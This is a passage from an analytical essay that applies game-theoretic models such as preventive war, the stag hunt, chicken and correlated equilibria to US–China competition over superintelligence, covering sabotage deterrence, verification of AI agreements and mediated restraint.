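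In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. This fear can lead to war even if the state expects no attack and neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. The declining state also has a commitment problem. It would keep its bargaining power if it could commit to fighting later rather than yielding, but everyone knows it will yield, so it may fight now.

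*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. An American promise never to use superintelligence to coerce China, even if sincere, would not bind a later American government.

### A model of the decision

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now. Having the whole prize for ever is then worth 1/0.1, or 10. The declining state would win a war with probability w1 now and w2 from the next period on. The winner keeps the whole prize, and war costs the declining state z per period whoever wins. It attacks if:

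(w1 − z)/0.1 > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, w2 − z)/0.1

The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the most the declining state can get by waiting. The rising state can offer it this period's whole prize, which is 1. From the next period on, the rising state will offer just enough to keep it from fighting, which is w2 − z, or nothing if a war would cost the declining state more than it could expect to win.

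| Situation | w1 | w2 | z | Fighting now | Waiting, at best | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power collapses | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Power slips a little | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.25 | No |
| Power collapses, but war is very costly | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Power collapses, but an attack would probably fail | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

When w1 is 0.5 and z is 0.2, the state attacks if w2 will be below about 0.42. If w1 is no more than 0.1 above z, the state never attacks, however weak it expects to become.

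This is Fearon's model with his single cost of war spread over all periods, except that his printed condition has no floor at zero. Without the floor, the rising state can demand more than the whole prize, so the condition predicts war even in the third row, where a state that could lose only the prize would do better to wait.

The result also depends on who sets the terms of peace. Fearon lets the rising state make all the offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a version in which the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a share of the prize. If that share is a fifth, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.17. A declining state that expects some say over the terms after it falls behind can therefore tolerate a much larger loss of power.

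Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the amount a rising state can secure by fighting grows more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war. In his version where war destroys a fifth of the prize, two evenly matched states can each secure 4 out of 10 by fighting, so peace saves 2. If the rising state's chance of winning then jumps from 0.5 to 0.95, it can secure 7.6 next period, which is worth 6.84 now. That gain of 2.84 exceeds the 2 saved by peace, so the declining state fights.

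So far the declining state has feared only its rival's dominance. Suppose it also thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the rival's project will escape control after the first period and leave both states with nothing. In the second row of the table, waiting is then worth 1 + 0.85 × 2.25, or about 2.9, and the state attacks if war would end the danger, even though its power has hardly declined. But if the winner would go on to build a system with the same 15 per cent risk, fighting is worth only about 2.6, and the state waits. Fear of losing control is therefore a reason for preventive war only if the war would keep both the winner and the loser from building such a system.

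### The dilemma of a leading project

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument against an American race to superintelligence. If foreign spies can steal the project's results, America's rivals will keep pace and the race will achieve little. If the spies can't, the rivals may conclude that only force will protect them. Tight security could also concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states in second place regularly went to war with the leader.

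They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held. The first is that its nuclear-armed rivals have not grasped what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race against them. The second is that America deceives them about its progress, but a project on that scale would leave traces in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The third is that China thinks its chance of winning is good enough to make an attack unnecessary, which would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

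In the model, all three conditions work by keeping the rival's own estimate of w2 high, and theft has the same effect. A leader whose secrets are stolen loses much of its advantage, but its rival also has less reason to attack. Better security could therefore make war more likely by preserving the lead, which is the usual argument for it. This effect is weaker if a stolen model would soon be obsolete, since the thief would still expect to fall behind.

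### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the motive for preventive attack as a source of deterrence. It expects rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack. If each side knows that the other can wreck such a project, neither should start one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

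*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals deters states from seeking AI dominance by default, without a negotiated treaty, because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. A rival would have a motive to disrupt a project whichever fear it held. If the project's owner kept control of a superintelligence, it could dominate the rival, and if the owner lost control, both could be destroyed. To stop sabotage from leading to a wider war, the paper recommends that governments agree on what would provoke sabotage and how each side would respond, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

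Sabotage deters a state from racing only if a failed attempt leaves it worse off than restraint would. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 6 from mutual restraint and 7 from racing alone. Suppose sabotage stops half of all attempts to race, and a state whose attempt fails goes back to 6. An attempt then yields 6.5 on average, which is still better than restraint. Failure has to lower the racer's payoff by more than 1, through wasted investment or retaliation, before restraint becomes the better choice.

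Whether the threat keeps the peace also depends on what each side can see. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the shifts in power most likely to cause war usually come from deliberate military investments, such as nuclear programmes. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack can deter it. If the investment can be hidden, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon in secret, and its rival may attack on suspicion. An AI project is also a deliberate investment, so their argument supports MAIM if governments can follow each other's progress and counts heavily against it if they can't.

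In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr repeats objections he first made with two RAND colleagues. He argues that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. An AI that was visibly and rapidly improving itself might be such a threshold, but it could leave very little time to act. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over something it had misread.

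Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to prevent one, which gives it a reason to hurry. He objects to the nuclear comparison because MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike.

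The objection about targets is weaker than the one about intelligence, because an attacker might only need to delay a project, which it could do without hitting every data centre. But a delay restores the old balance only briefly, so the attacker would have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would give the target more reason to disperse its work or retaliate.

Root's series of games gives a bleaker picture of sabotage than MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to produce restraint. In Root's opening prisoner's dilemma, both countries choose sabotage, and each of the next three additions (wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes) makes the situation less stable.

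Repetition makes matters worse here, although it is the usual cure for a prisoner's dilemma. One reason, as Fearon's gunslingers suggest, is that nobody can count on a later round if a wonder weapon might end the game in this one. Only Root's last addition, accumulating shared risks, might improve matters, by leading the two countries to cooperate on stopping the spread of dangerous systems. Fear of a rival's dominance drives the first four games, and the two countries will cooperate in the fifth only if their fear of a shared disaster outweighs it.

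### Averting an attack

Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging an attack on AI projects into three approaches, each of which changes a different part of the attacker's calculation. Protection lowers w1, the chance that an attack will work. Threats of retaliation raise z, and reassurance makes waiting more attractive.

Protection includes hiding facilities, hardening them, and building spare capacity so that no single loss is fatal. It costs money in advance, may slow the work it protects, and can fail if an attacker finds one weak point the defender missed. Poor odds alone may not deter an attacker who would lose little by trying. Protection also takes time. In the model, a rival that sees the leader's defences going up knows that its chance of a successful attack will be lower next year, so it has a reason to attack this year.

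The United States and China can credibly threaten to retaliate against a large attack because both have nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces. Mueller expects that some smaller attacks would be too minor for anyone to believe a nuclear threat. The threat of a reply in kind may not deter them either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to cripple a better one. Mueller and his colleagues compare this to giving up a rook for a queen. Clear red lines make a threat more believable, but an opponent can also use them to judge how far it can go without being punished.

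A government can't retaliate if it doesn't know who attacked it. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but an attacker might hope to conceal a subtler operation. Mueller thinks attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Better ways to trace attacks are useful under all three approaches and threaten nobody, so they are one of the few measures with no obvious drawback for stability.

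Reassurance tries to make the future bearable for a state that expects to fall behind. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in a race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. He mentions joint AI development, exchanges of technology and more openness about government intentions. But a leading state can withdraw these rewards once it no longer needs its rival's patience, which is the commitment problem again. Rewards therefore work best if they continue as long as both sides behave well and neither side would gain much by ending them.

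These approaches can work against each other. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres far from cities so that an attack on them would kill few people and be less likely to escalate. Mueller observes that a government trying to deter an attack could do the opposite and place likely targets near civilians, which would make its threat to retaliate more credible. Similarly, a state can't both protect its projects as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rival.

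Mazarr proposes promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough. But a country that invests in AI to avoid falling behind may look to its rival as if it is trying to get ahead. Resilience is less provocative, especially the kind that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, which includes developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. A country that could counter those weapons would have a higher w2, and so less reason to attack a rival that overtook it.

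### Peaceful outcomes that remain

A slower shift in power can avert preventive war by making a bargain possible. In the first row of the table, the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.05 in one period, and it attacks. Suppose the drop takes four periods instead, passing through 0.43, 0.35 and 0.26. The rising state can now prevent an attack at every step, but only by giving the declining state about 93, 95, 96 and 60 per cent of the prize in successive periods before taking everything itself. It is hard to think of anything a leading AI power could hand over on that scale.

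Powell describes a related result for states that bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as territory. They never fight if each concession changes the balance only slightly, but patient states may go to war if one more concession would produce a sudden jump in power, as when an army gains a mountain pass. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would be safer than the sudden jump of an intelligence explosion. Mutual restraint would make gradual progress more likely, so it reduces the danger of war as well as the danger of losing control.

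A rising state can also share the source of its strength. Fearon points out that it may want to give up or limit some of its new power to avoid an attack. European states did something similar when one of them gained territory and let others make compensating gains. The sharing need not be equal. With w1 at 0.5 and z at 0.2, the leader only has to leave its rival with a w2 of about 0.42. For AI, sharing might mean joint control of the most capable systems, or guaranteed access to them.

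Concessions are hard to make because whatever a state gives away strengthens its rival in the next negotiation. Stalin seems to have thought a few tiny Finnish islands necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them in 1939, largely because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A government asked to share its best AI would have the same worry, and copies of a model are harder to take back than territory.

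Mutual vulnerability needs less trust. Fearon later argued that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, which amounts to claiming that z will stay very large. A war with a nuclear-armed power could easily do more damage than the whole prize is worth. The timing also discourages preventive war. Chinese leaders might fear that American AI will one day neutralise their missiles, but American missiles could still destroy Chinese cities today, so a preventive attack would be just as dangerous as any other attack on the United States.

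Katzke and Futerman reply that a state might expect a limited attack to stay limited. Suppose such an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1 per period if it stays contained and by 2 if it leads to nuclear war. If w1 is 0.5 and w2 is 0.05, the attacker holds back only if it thinks the chance of nuclear war is above about 16 per cent. Nuclear weapons therefore deter an open assault much better than they deter sabotage that its planners believe they can control.

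Extending mutual vulnerability to AI projects would be harder. According to Mueller, nuclear vulnerability lasted mainly because missile defence is so difficult, not because the United States wanted to remain vulnerable. The American AI industry is large, mostly privately owned and has ample spare capacity. The US government would have to deliberately keep it vulnerable for years, while companies had strong reasons to protect themselves.

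## The stag hunt and the trust it requires

In a stag hunt, restraint can last without penalties or threats of attack, as long as each side expects the other to hold back. But mutual racing is just as stable, so two governments could spend years in a race that both would rather not run, each making its best choice given what the other was doing.

### How sure a state has to be

Suppose a government thinks its rival will show restraint with probability t. Restraint is then worth tR + (1 − t)S on average, and racing is worth tT + (1 − t)P. Restraint is the better choice if t is above:

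t* = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

This is the required confidence. P − S is what a state loses by holding back while its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing while its rival holds back. In the stag hunt used so far, where R, T, S and P are 6, 5, 1 and 3, these differences are 2 and 1, so t* is two thirds. A state that is 70 per cent sure its rival will hold back does slightly better by holding back too (4.5 against 4.4), while one that is 60 per cent sure does slightly better by racing (4.2 against 4).

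In terms of the racing gain and the two risks, t* is (g − d)/(c − d), which reduces to g/c under weakest-link risk, where d is 0. Fear of a rival's dominance raises g. If g rises from 2 to 2.5 while c stays at 3, the required confidence rises to 83 per cent. Once g passes 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence is enough. Fear of losing control raises c, which lowers the required confidence. It falls to 10 per cent if c rises from 3 to 20 while g stays at 2.

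The trust that restraint requires never falls to zero under weakest-link risk. Suppose c is 20 for a government, ten times what it gains by racing, and the government is 95 per cent sure that its rival is racing. Restraint is worth −14.9 and racing −13.9, so it should race. Its restraint would almost certainly prevent none of the danger and would make its rival more likely to win. A government that planned only for the worst case would race in every stag hunt, however much it trusted its rival, because S is always the lowest payoff.

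### How doubt spreads

A hunter who prefers the stag may still doubt that the others will stay at their posts. Jervis suggests that another hunter might misunderstand the situation, be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or doubt someone else in the group. Doubt about whether the other side trusts you can ruin cooperation even between two states that know each other's preferences. Suppose Washington is certain that Beijing would like mutual restraint, but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Beijing expects an American race and will therefore race itself. Washington is then only 60 per cent sure of Chinese restraint, so it races. Talking about such doubts can make them worse, since a hunter who hears that the others suspect him has more reason to expect them to leave.

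Promises are more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that promises restraint does best to keep its promise if its rival believes it. But a government that intends to race also gains if its rival holds back, getting 5 instead of 3, so it might make the same promise. Katzke and Futerman describe a public commitment as a weak device that works by putting a state's credibility at risk. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change the order of the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

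Visible restraint may be more persuasive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's opponent is much less likely to race if the country itself holds back. If they are right, a government should use a different t for each of its choices. Suppose the probability that China shows restraint is 80 per cent if the United States holds back and 50 per cent if the United States races. American restraint is then worth 5 and racing 4, whereas a probability of 50 per cent in both cases would favour racing. American restraint can only influence China if China sees it in time to respond.

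### What makes cooperation easier

Jervis asked what would make states more likely to cooperate despite such fears. Four of his variables are the payoffs, and a fifth is each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. The table gives an AI counterpart for each payoff. It also shows how the confidence required in the stag hunt changes from 67 per cent when that payoff alone moves by 1 or 2 points.

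| Variable | Helpful change | AI counterpart | t* after a change of 1 | t* after a change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from mutual restraint | R rises | Joint safety research; more time to learn how to control AI | 50% | 40% |
| Gain from exploiting the other | T falls | Nuclear forces that the leader in AI cannot disarm | 50% | 40% |
| Cost of being exploited | S rises | Strong cyber defences; guaranteed access to the leader's AI | 50% | 0% |
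| Cost of mutual racing | P falls | A second project that adds to the danger | 50% | 0% |

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five factors that help AI companies cooperate on safety: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperation, low exposure to a partner that cheats, little advantage from cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. These factors match Jervis's variables one for one.

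A change of one point has the same effect whichever payoff it applies to, but a second point does not. If S rises by 2 or P falls by 2, a state no longer loses anything by holding back while its rival races, so it can do without trust. Raising R or lowering T makes restraint more attractive without removing the fear of being exploited. (Lowering P can also backfire, by turning a prisoner's dilemma into chicken.)

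Jervis thought the harm a state would suffer if exploited was the strongest influence. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate small disturbances on the Continent because it would still have time to stop an aggressor who had shown his intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it wanted to intervene early. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. The AI equivalent is a state that could recover from a rival's head start, whether by catching up quickly or by being hard to coerce in the meantime.

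A state can also help its rival feel less exposed. Around 1960, some American defence analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since a less vulnerable Soviet Union would be easier to cooperate with. By the same logic, an American government that wanted Chinese restraint would have some interest in China's nuclear deterrent surviving advances in American AI, although a surviving deterrent would also leave the United States with less power to coerce China.

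The leader might instead try to show that it will not abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince its rival that it will respect the rival's sovereignty, because the rival might otherwise start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader's gain from exploiting its advantage depends on what kind of state it is and on the signal it has sent. A signal is more convincing if it reduces what the leader would gain from later exploitation, because a state with bad intentions would be less willing to send it. If the rival believes the signal, it has less to fear from coming second, so S rises.

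Changes to R and T may be harder to rely on. Jervis points out that the gains from trade are rarely enough to prevent war between states with large and varied economies. Before the Second World War, for example, the United States was Japan's most important trading partner. So selling China more chips might not do much by itself to encourage restraint. T is lower if a lead in AI doesn't bring political gains or doesn't last. Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter a market late can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

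Expectations depend partly on whether leaders can imagine how they look to others. In 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty, and Acheson agreed. A government that thinks this way will take its rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. An American or Chinese leader who regards his own country's AI programme as obviously defensive could make the same mistake. Jervis also describes the opposite error, which British leaders made in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

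### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis adds two variables that affect several parts of the game. The first is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when destroying an enemy's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. That advantage raises T and lowers S, because a lead is worth more to its holder and does more harm to the other side. AI would tip the balance towards offence if it could find hidden missiles, or if it helped attackers break into networks faster than defenders could repair them. If it mainly helped defenders fix their software, it would lower T and raise S.

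Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can do as much harm as the balance itself. By 1914, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an enormous advantage, but European leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, so each side felt pressure to strike first. Jervis writes that if the leaders had known, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

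The second variable is whether a state's defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. If they do, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning of an attack, and agree to ban the weapons that are most useful for attacking. Being able to tell the two apart mainly changes t, but it also lets a state protect itself, and so raise its own S, without frightening its rival. Fortifications are fairly clearly defensive because they cannot move. AI is much harder to classify, since the same model might find software flaws for a defender to fix or an attacker to use.

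For Jervis, the worst situation is one in which offence has the advantage and nobody can tell it from defence. Even peaceful states then buy the weapons an aggressor would buy and are tempted to use them first. Europe came close to this before 1914 because its leaders believed that offence had the advantage. AI could produce something similar if governments came to think that a lead would let them disarm a rival, and if they could not tell a rival's safety work from a bid for dominance. If defence had the advantage and looked different from offence, states would have little to fear from each other's preparations.

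### Do the arguments for racing imply a stag hunt?

Advocates of racing, according to Katzke and Futerman, believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman assume both beliefs without arguing for them, to show that the case for racing defeats itself. A system that could overwhelm any army would threaten its own makers once they lost control of it. It would also have to improve very quickly to gain a decisive lead, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people in charge power over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, which would make a coup easier.

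They conclude that each state would prefer nobody to build superintelligence, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. With their payoffs (R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0), t* is 1/(8 + 1), or one ninth.

The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are not enough to establish this conclusion, because the game is a stag hunt only if c exceeds g. A decisive advantage would increase both c, by making a catastrophe worse, and g, by making first place more valuable. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they can't show which increase is larger.

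Their assumption that states mainly want to survive is more helpful. If a rival has truly stopped, a state that wants only security has little to gain by building superintelligence alone, and even a modest risk should deter it. But this holds only if the halt is complete and lasting. A government that expects its rival to change course in five years has a defensive reason to build now.

Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred that nobody build superintelligence. The game would still be a stag hunt, but restraint would require a great deal of trust. If R exceeded T by only 0.1 in the stag hunt used here, the required trust, t*, would be 95 per cent. In one of their examples, a state that is 80 per cent sure of its rival's restraint still builds.

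They also say that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. That may not hold if other payoffs change too. In their table, the gap is 9. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the gap would stay the same, but the required confidence would rise from one ninth to one half, because a state would give up very little by racing while its rival held back.

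### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt in three steps

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, and revise it as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | S | P | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
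| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| Winning is less likely to be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Borderline | 100% |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt | 33% |

The first revision makes mutual racing worse but leaves the game unchanged, because a state still wants to race alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer dominant after the second revision. But a state still never does worse by racing, and it does better unless its rival is certain to hold back. Only the last revision gives a state an advantage from holding back.

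That revision is also the least secure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R from 3 to 5 because cooperation would limit the risks of AI and might make war less likely. To get these benefits, the two states would have to do more than refrain from racing. They would also have to cooperate actively, for example by agreeing on safety rules, checking compliance and sharing research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely this is. If the states merely held back, R would stay at 3 and the required confidence at 100 per cent.

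Their case may not need the last step. They subtract the danger of racing only when both states race, although a lone racer could also cause a catastrophe. If one racer is as dangerous as two, T and S should each fall by 1 at the first revision, to 3 and −1. Doubts about a decisive lead would then lower T to 2 and, by making second place less bad, raise S back to 0. The payoffs, in the order of the table, would be 3, 2, 0 and 1. That is a stag hunt with a required confidence of 50 per cent, before counting any extra benefits of cooperation.

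All these numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tell readers not to put much weight on anything except the order of the numbers. Readers can infer from the order that trust could sustain restraint, but not how much trust would be needed.

Roussel and colleagues calculate their payoffs instead of choosing them. For the equal rivals considered earlier, at the lower level of technological uncertainty, their formulas give a required confidence of about 79 per cent if the harm from a catastrophe is twice the value of a safe win. The required confidence falls to 48 per cent if the harm is three times that value and to 20 per cent if it is five times that value.

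These figures depend on the estimate of risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk of catastrophe partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. They note that median forecasts for human extinction alone are often around 5 per cent. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, the confidence required by a government that weighs catastrophe at three times the value of winning would rise from 48 to 95 per cent. This calculation allows for the smaller gain in speed that their model gives a state that takes fewer risks. Two governments that agree about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore need very different amounts of trust if they disagree about how likely it is.

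### How good verification has to be

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verification gives one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Katzke and Futerman observe that the confidence required in a stag hunt is always less than certainty, so imperfect verification can still make cooperation possible.

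Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, and that inspectors would catch half of all violations. In 100 such situations, the rival would be complying in 50 and cheating without being caught in 25. If the inspectors find nothing, the government can therefore be 50/75, or two thirds, sure that its rival is complying, which is just enough to justify cooperating in the stag hunt. If it had begun only 20 per cent sure, the inspectors would have to catch about 88 per cent of violations to give it the same confidence, so states that already distrust each other need much better inspections.

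Inspections also make cheating less rewarding if they detect it early enough for the other state to respond. If inspectors catch half of violations in time, and the victim then joins the race, a cheat expects 4 instead of 5 and its victim expects 2 instead of 1. The required confidence falls from two thirds to one third. Under weakest-link risk, the formula is (1 − q)g/c, where q is the chance of catching a violation in time. If g is 2 and c is 3, catching 90 per cent of violations in time would reduce the required confidence to about 7 per cent. Katzke and Futerman say that verification does not change the game's payoffs, but in their account it deters cheating because a visible violation leads both sides to race, which lowers what a would-be cheat can expect.

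*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how inspectors might monitor projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that each state uses its declared chips as it claims and has no hidden data centres. The paper describes six ways to do this. Security features built into the chips could record what the chips do, devices could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies could provide evidence without new hardware.

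The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. A government could probably evade the technical ones until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure. If each of the three human sources independently caught 30 per cent of violations, together they would catch 66 per cent. In the stag hunt, that would reduce the required confidence to about 23 per cent, provided the warning came in time. But a government that staffed a secret project only with loyal people could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, so the true detection rate might be much lower. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of all three is unclear.

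Inspection can also make the inspected state less secure, because it may have to reveal secrets to prove that it is complying. This problem is worse when the same AI serves civilian and military purposes. Katzke and Futerman think states would accept some exposure because the benefits of avoiding a race are so large. A government that feared a rival's dominance might still refuse if inspectors could learn how to copy its best models.

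Jervis suggests that states can also build trust by dividing one large bargain into many small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. Two states might begin by delaying one generation of models and extend the delay only if inspectors found no violations. This would work less well near a sudden jump in capability, since a state that cheated then could gain too much for the other to recover.

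False alarms are a separate danger. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure its rival is complying, and its inspectors catch half of violations but also raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the rival is complying. After an alarm, the government's confidence drops to 44 per cent. If it needs to be two-thirds sure to keep cooperating, it would start racing, quite possibly against a rival that had kept its promise. A government that needs only 10 per cent confidence could ask for another inspection first.

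## Chicken, where the worst outcome is that both race

In a stag hunt, a state should do what it expects its rival to do, but in chicken it should do the opposite. With T, R, S and P at 7, 6, 3 and 1, a state whose rival restrains gets 7 by racing and 6 by restraining. If the rival is certain to race, the state gets only 1 by racing and 3 by restraining.

Trust therefore encourages racing, the reverse of its effect in the stag hunt. A state that is 80 per cent sure of its rival's restraint expects 5.8 from racing and 5.4 from restraint, so it races. A state that is only 50 per cent sure expects 4 from racing and 4.5 from restraint, so it holds back. The dividing line is again two thirds, but restraint is now the better choice below it. Inspections that prove a rival is holding back can do harm here, because they remove the doubt that kept the other state cautious.

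### Three equilibria

In two of the equilibria, one state races while the other yields. Each state wants to be the one that races, but the game does not determine which will.

In the third equilibrium, both states restrain with the same probability t, which leaves each rival indifferent between restraining and racing. Restraint is worth 6t + 3(1 − t) to the rival and racing is worth 7t + (1 − t), and these are equal when t is two thirds. Both states restrain four times in nine, one races alone four times in nine, and both race one time in nine. Each state's average payoff is 5. Governments do not choose at random, but the equilibrium doesn't require them to. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, lets each player make a definite choice and treats the probabilities as the other players' uncertainty about it.

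The two fears change this equilibrium in opposite ways. Each state restrains itself with probability t = (d − g)/(d − c), where g is the gain from racing and c and d are the two risks. With g = 2, c = 1 and d = 4, each restrains itself two-thirds of the time, and the chance that both race is 11 per cent. If fear of the rival's dominance raises g to 3, each restrains itself only a third of the time, and the chance that both race rises to 44 per cent. If fear of losing control instead raises c and d by half, each restrains itself eight times in nine, and the chance that both race falls to about 1 per cent.

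Mutual restraint is unstable if the states play only once. Repetition helps more than it does in the prisoner's dilemma, because the victim of cheating can race from then on, and the cheat's best reply is to yield. The cheat gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in each later one, so a one-in-four chance of another round is enough to deter cheating, compared with one in two in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. But if AGI might arrive before the victim can respond, the threat no longer deters cheating. The peaceful outcome most likely to last is then one in which one state develops AGI and the other gives way.

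### What a mediator could add

A mediator that both states trusted could improve on the average of 5. Suppose it chooses with equal probability among mutual restraint and the two one-sided races, then tells each state only its own instruction. Both states know the odds.

A state told to race can infer that its rival was told to restrain, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A state told to restrain knows that its rival is equally likely to have been told to race or to restrain, so it expects (6 + 3)/2, or 4.5, from obeying and (7 + 1)/2, or 4, from racing. Both therefore obey, they never race together, and the average payoff is (6 + 7 + 3)/3, or 5.33. In Aumann's example, which has slightly different payoffs, the same arrangement raises the average from 4.67 to 5.

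A mediator can't recommend mutual restraint every time. If it recommended this more than half the time, and split the rest evenly between the two outcomes where only one state races, a state told to restrain would be more than two thirds sure that its rival was restraining too, and so it would race.

| How the states decide | Both restrain | One races | Both race | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
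| Each is unpredictable to the other | 44% | 44% | 11% | 5 |
| A coin toss picks the racer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Mediator with equal chances | 33% | 67% | 0% | 5.33 |
| Mediator that recommends mutual restraint half the time | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5.5 |

People obey such a mediator only some of the time. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had 192 people, mostly students, play chicken for money against changing opponents. When the mediator's recommended outcomes were equally likely, participants followed the advice 73 per cent of the time. Both players still chose the aggressive option in 14 per cent of games, compared with 16 per cent without advice. Average earnings rose only from 5.39 to 5.44, while full obedience would have given 6.33. With advice based on a coin toss, both players were aggressive in 11 per cent of games and average earnings were 5.65,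 though the differences in earnings between the kinds of advice were not statistically significant. When the mediator recommended mutual cooperation 80 per cent of the time, players told to cooperate did so no more often than they would have by chance, as the theory predicts.

The mediator's advantage depends on each state acting before it sees what the other does, which is a further difficulty for AI because development takes years. A state that restrained itself as instructed, and later saw its rival doing the same, would do better to start racing. The more closely two states can watch each other, the less a mediator can do beyond deciding which of them races.

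### Commitment and brinkmanship

Without a mediator, the advantage goes to whichever state commits itself first. If one state visibly binds itself to race, the other's best reply is to yield. A state might bind itself through spending that is hard to recover, or through a leader's public pledge that would be humiliating to break. If both states bind themselves before either notices the other's commitment, both race and get 1.

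A verbal threat to race whatever happens is less convincing, since a state that carried it out against a racing rival would get 1 instead of 3. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating one's own intentions, because a threat of war must not sound like a bluff. One solution is to seem not to care about the risk. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) describes the strange conclusion that the most effective rational strategy in chicken is to display an irrational commitment to lethal risk. A player can't opt out, because refusing to play amounts to swerving.

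A government playing chicken has a reason to hide any fear of losing control. In a stag hunt, admitting the fear would reassure the rival, but in chicken the rival would conclude that it can race safely. An official who dismisses the dangers of AI may therefore be sincere or may be bargaining, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

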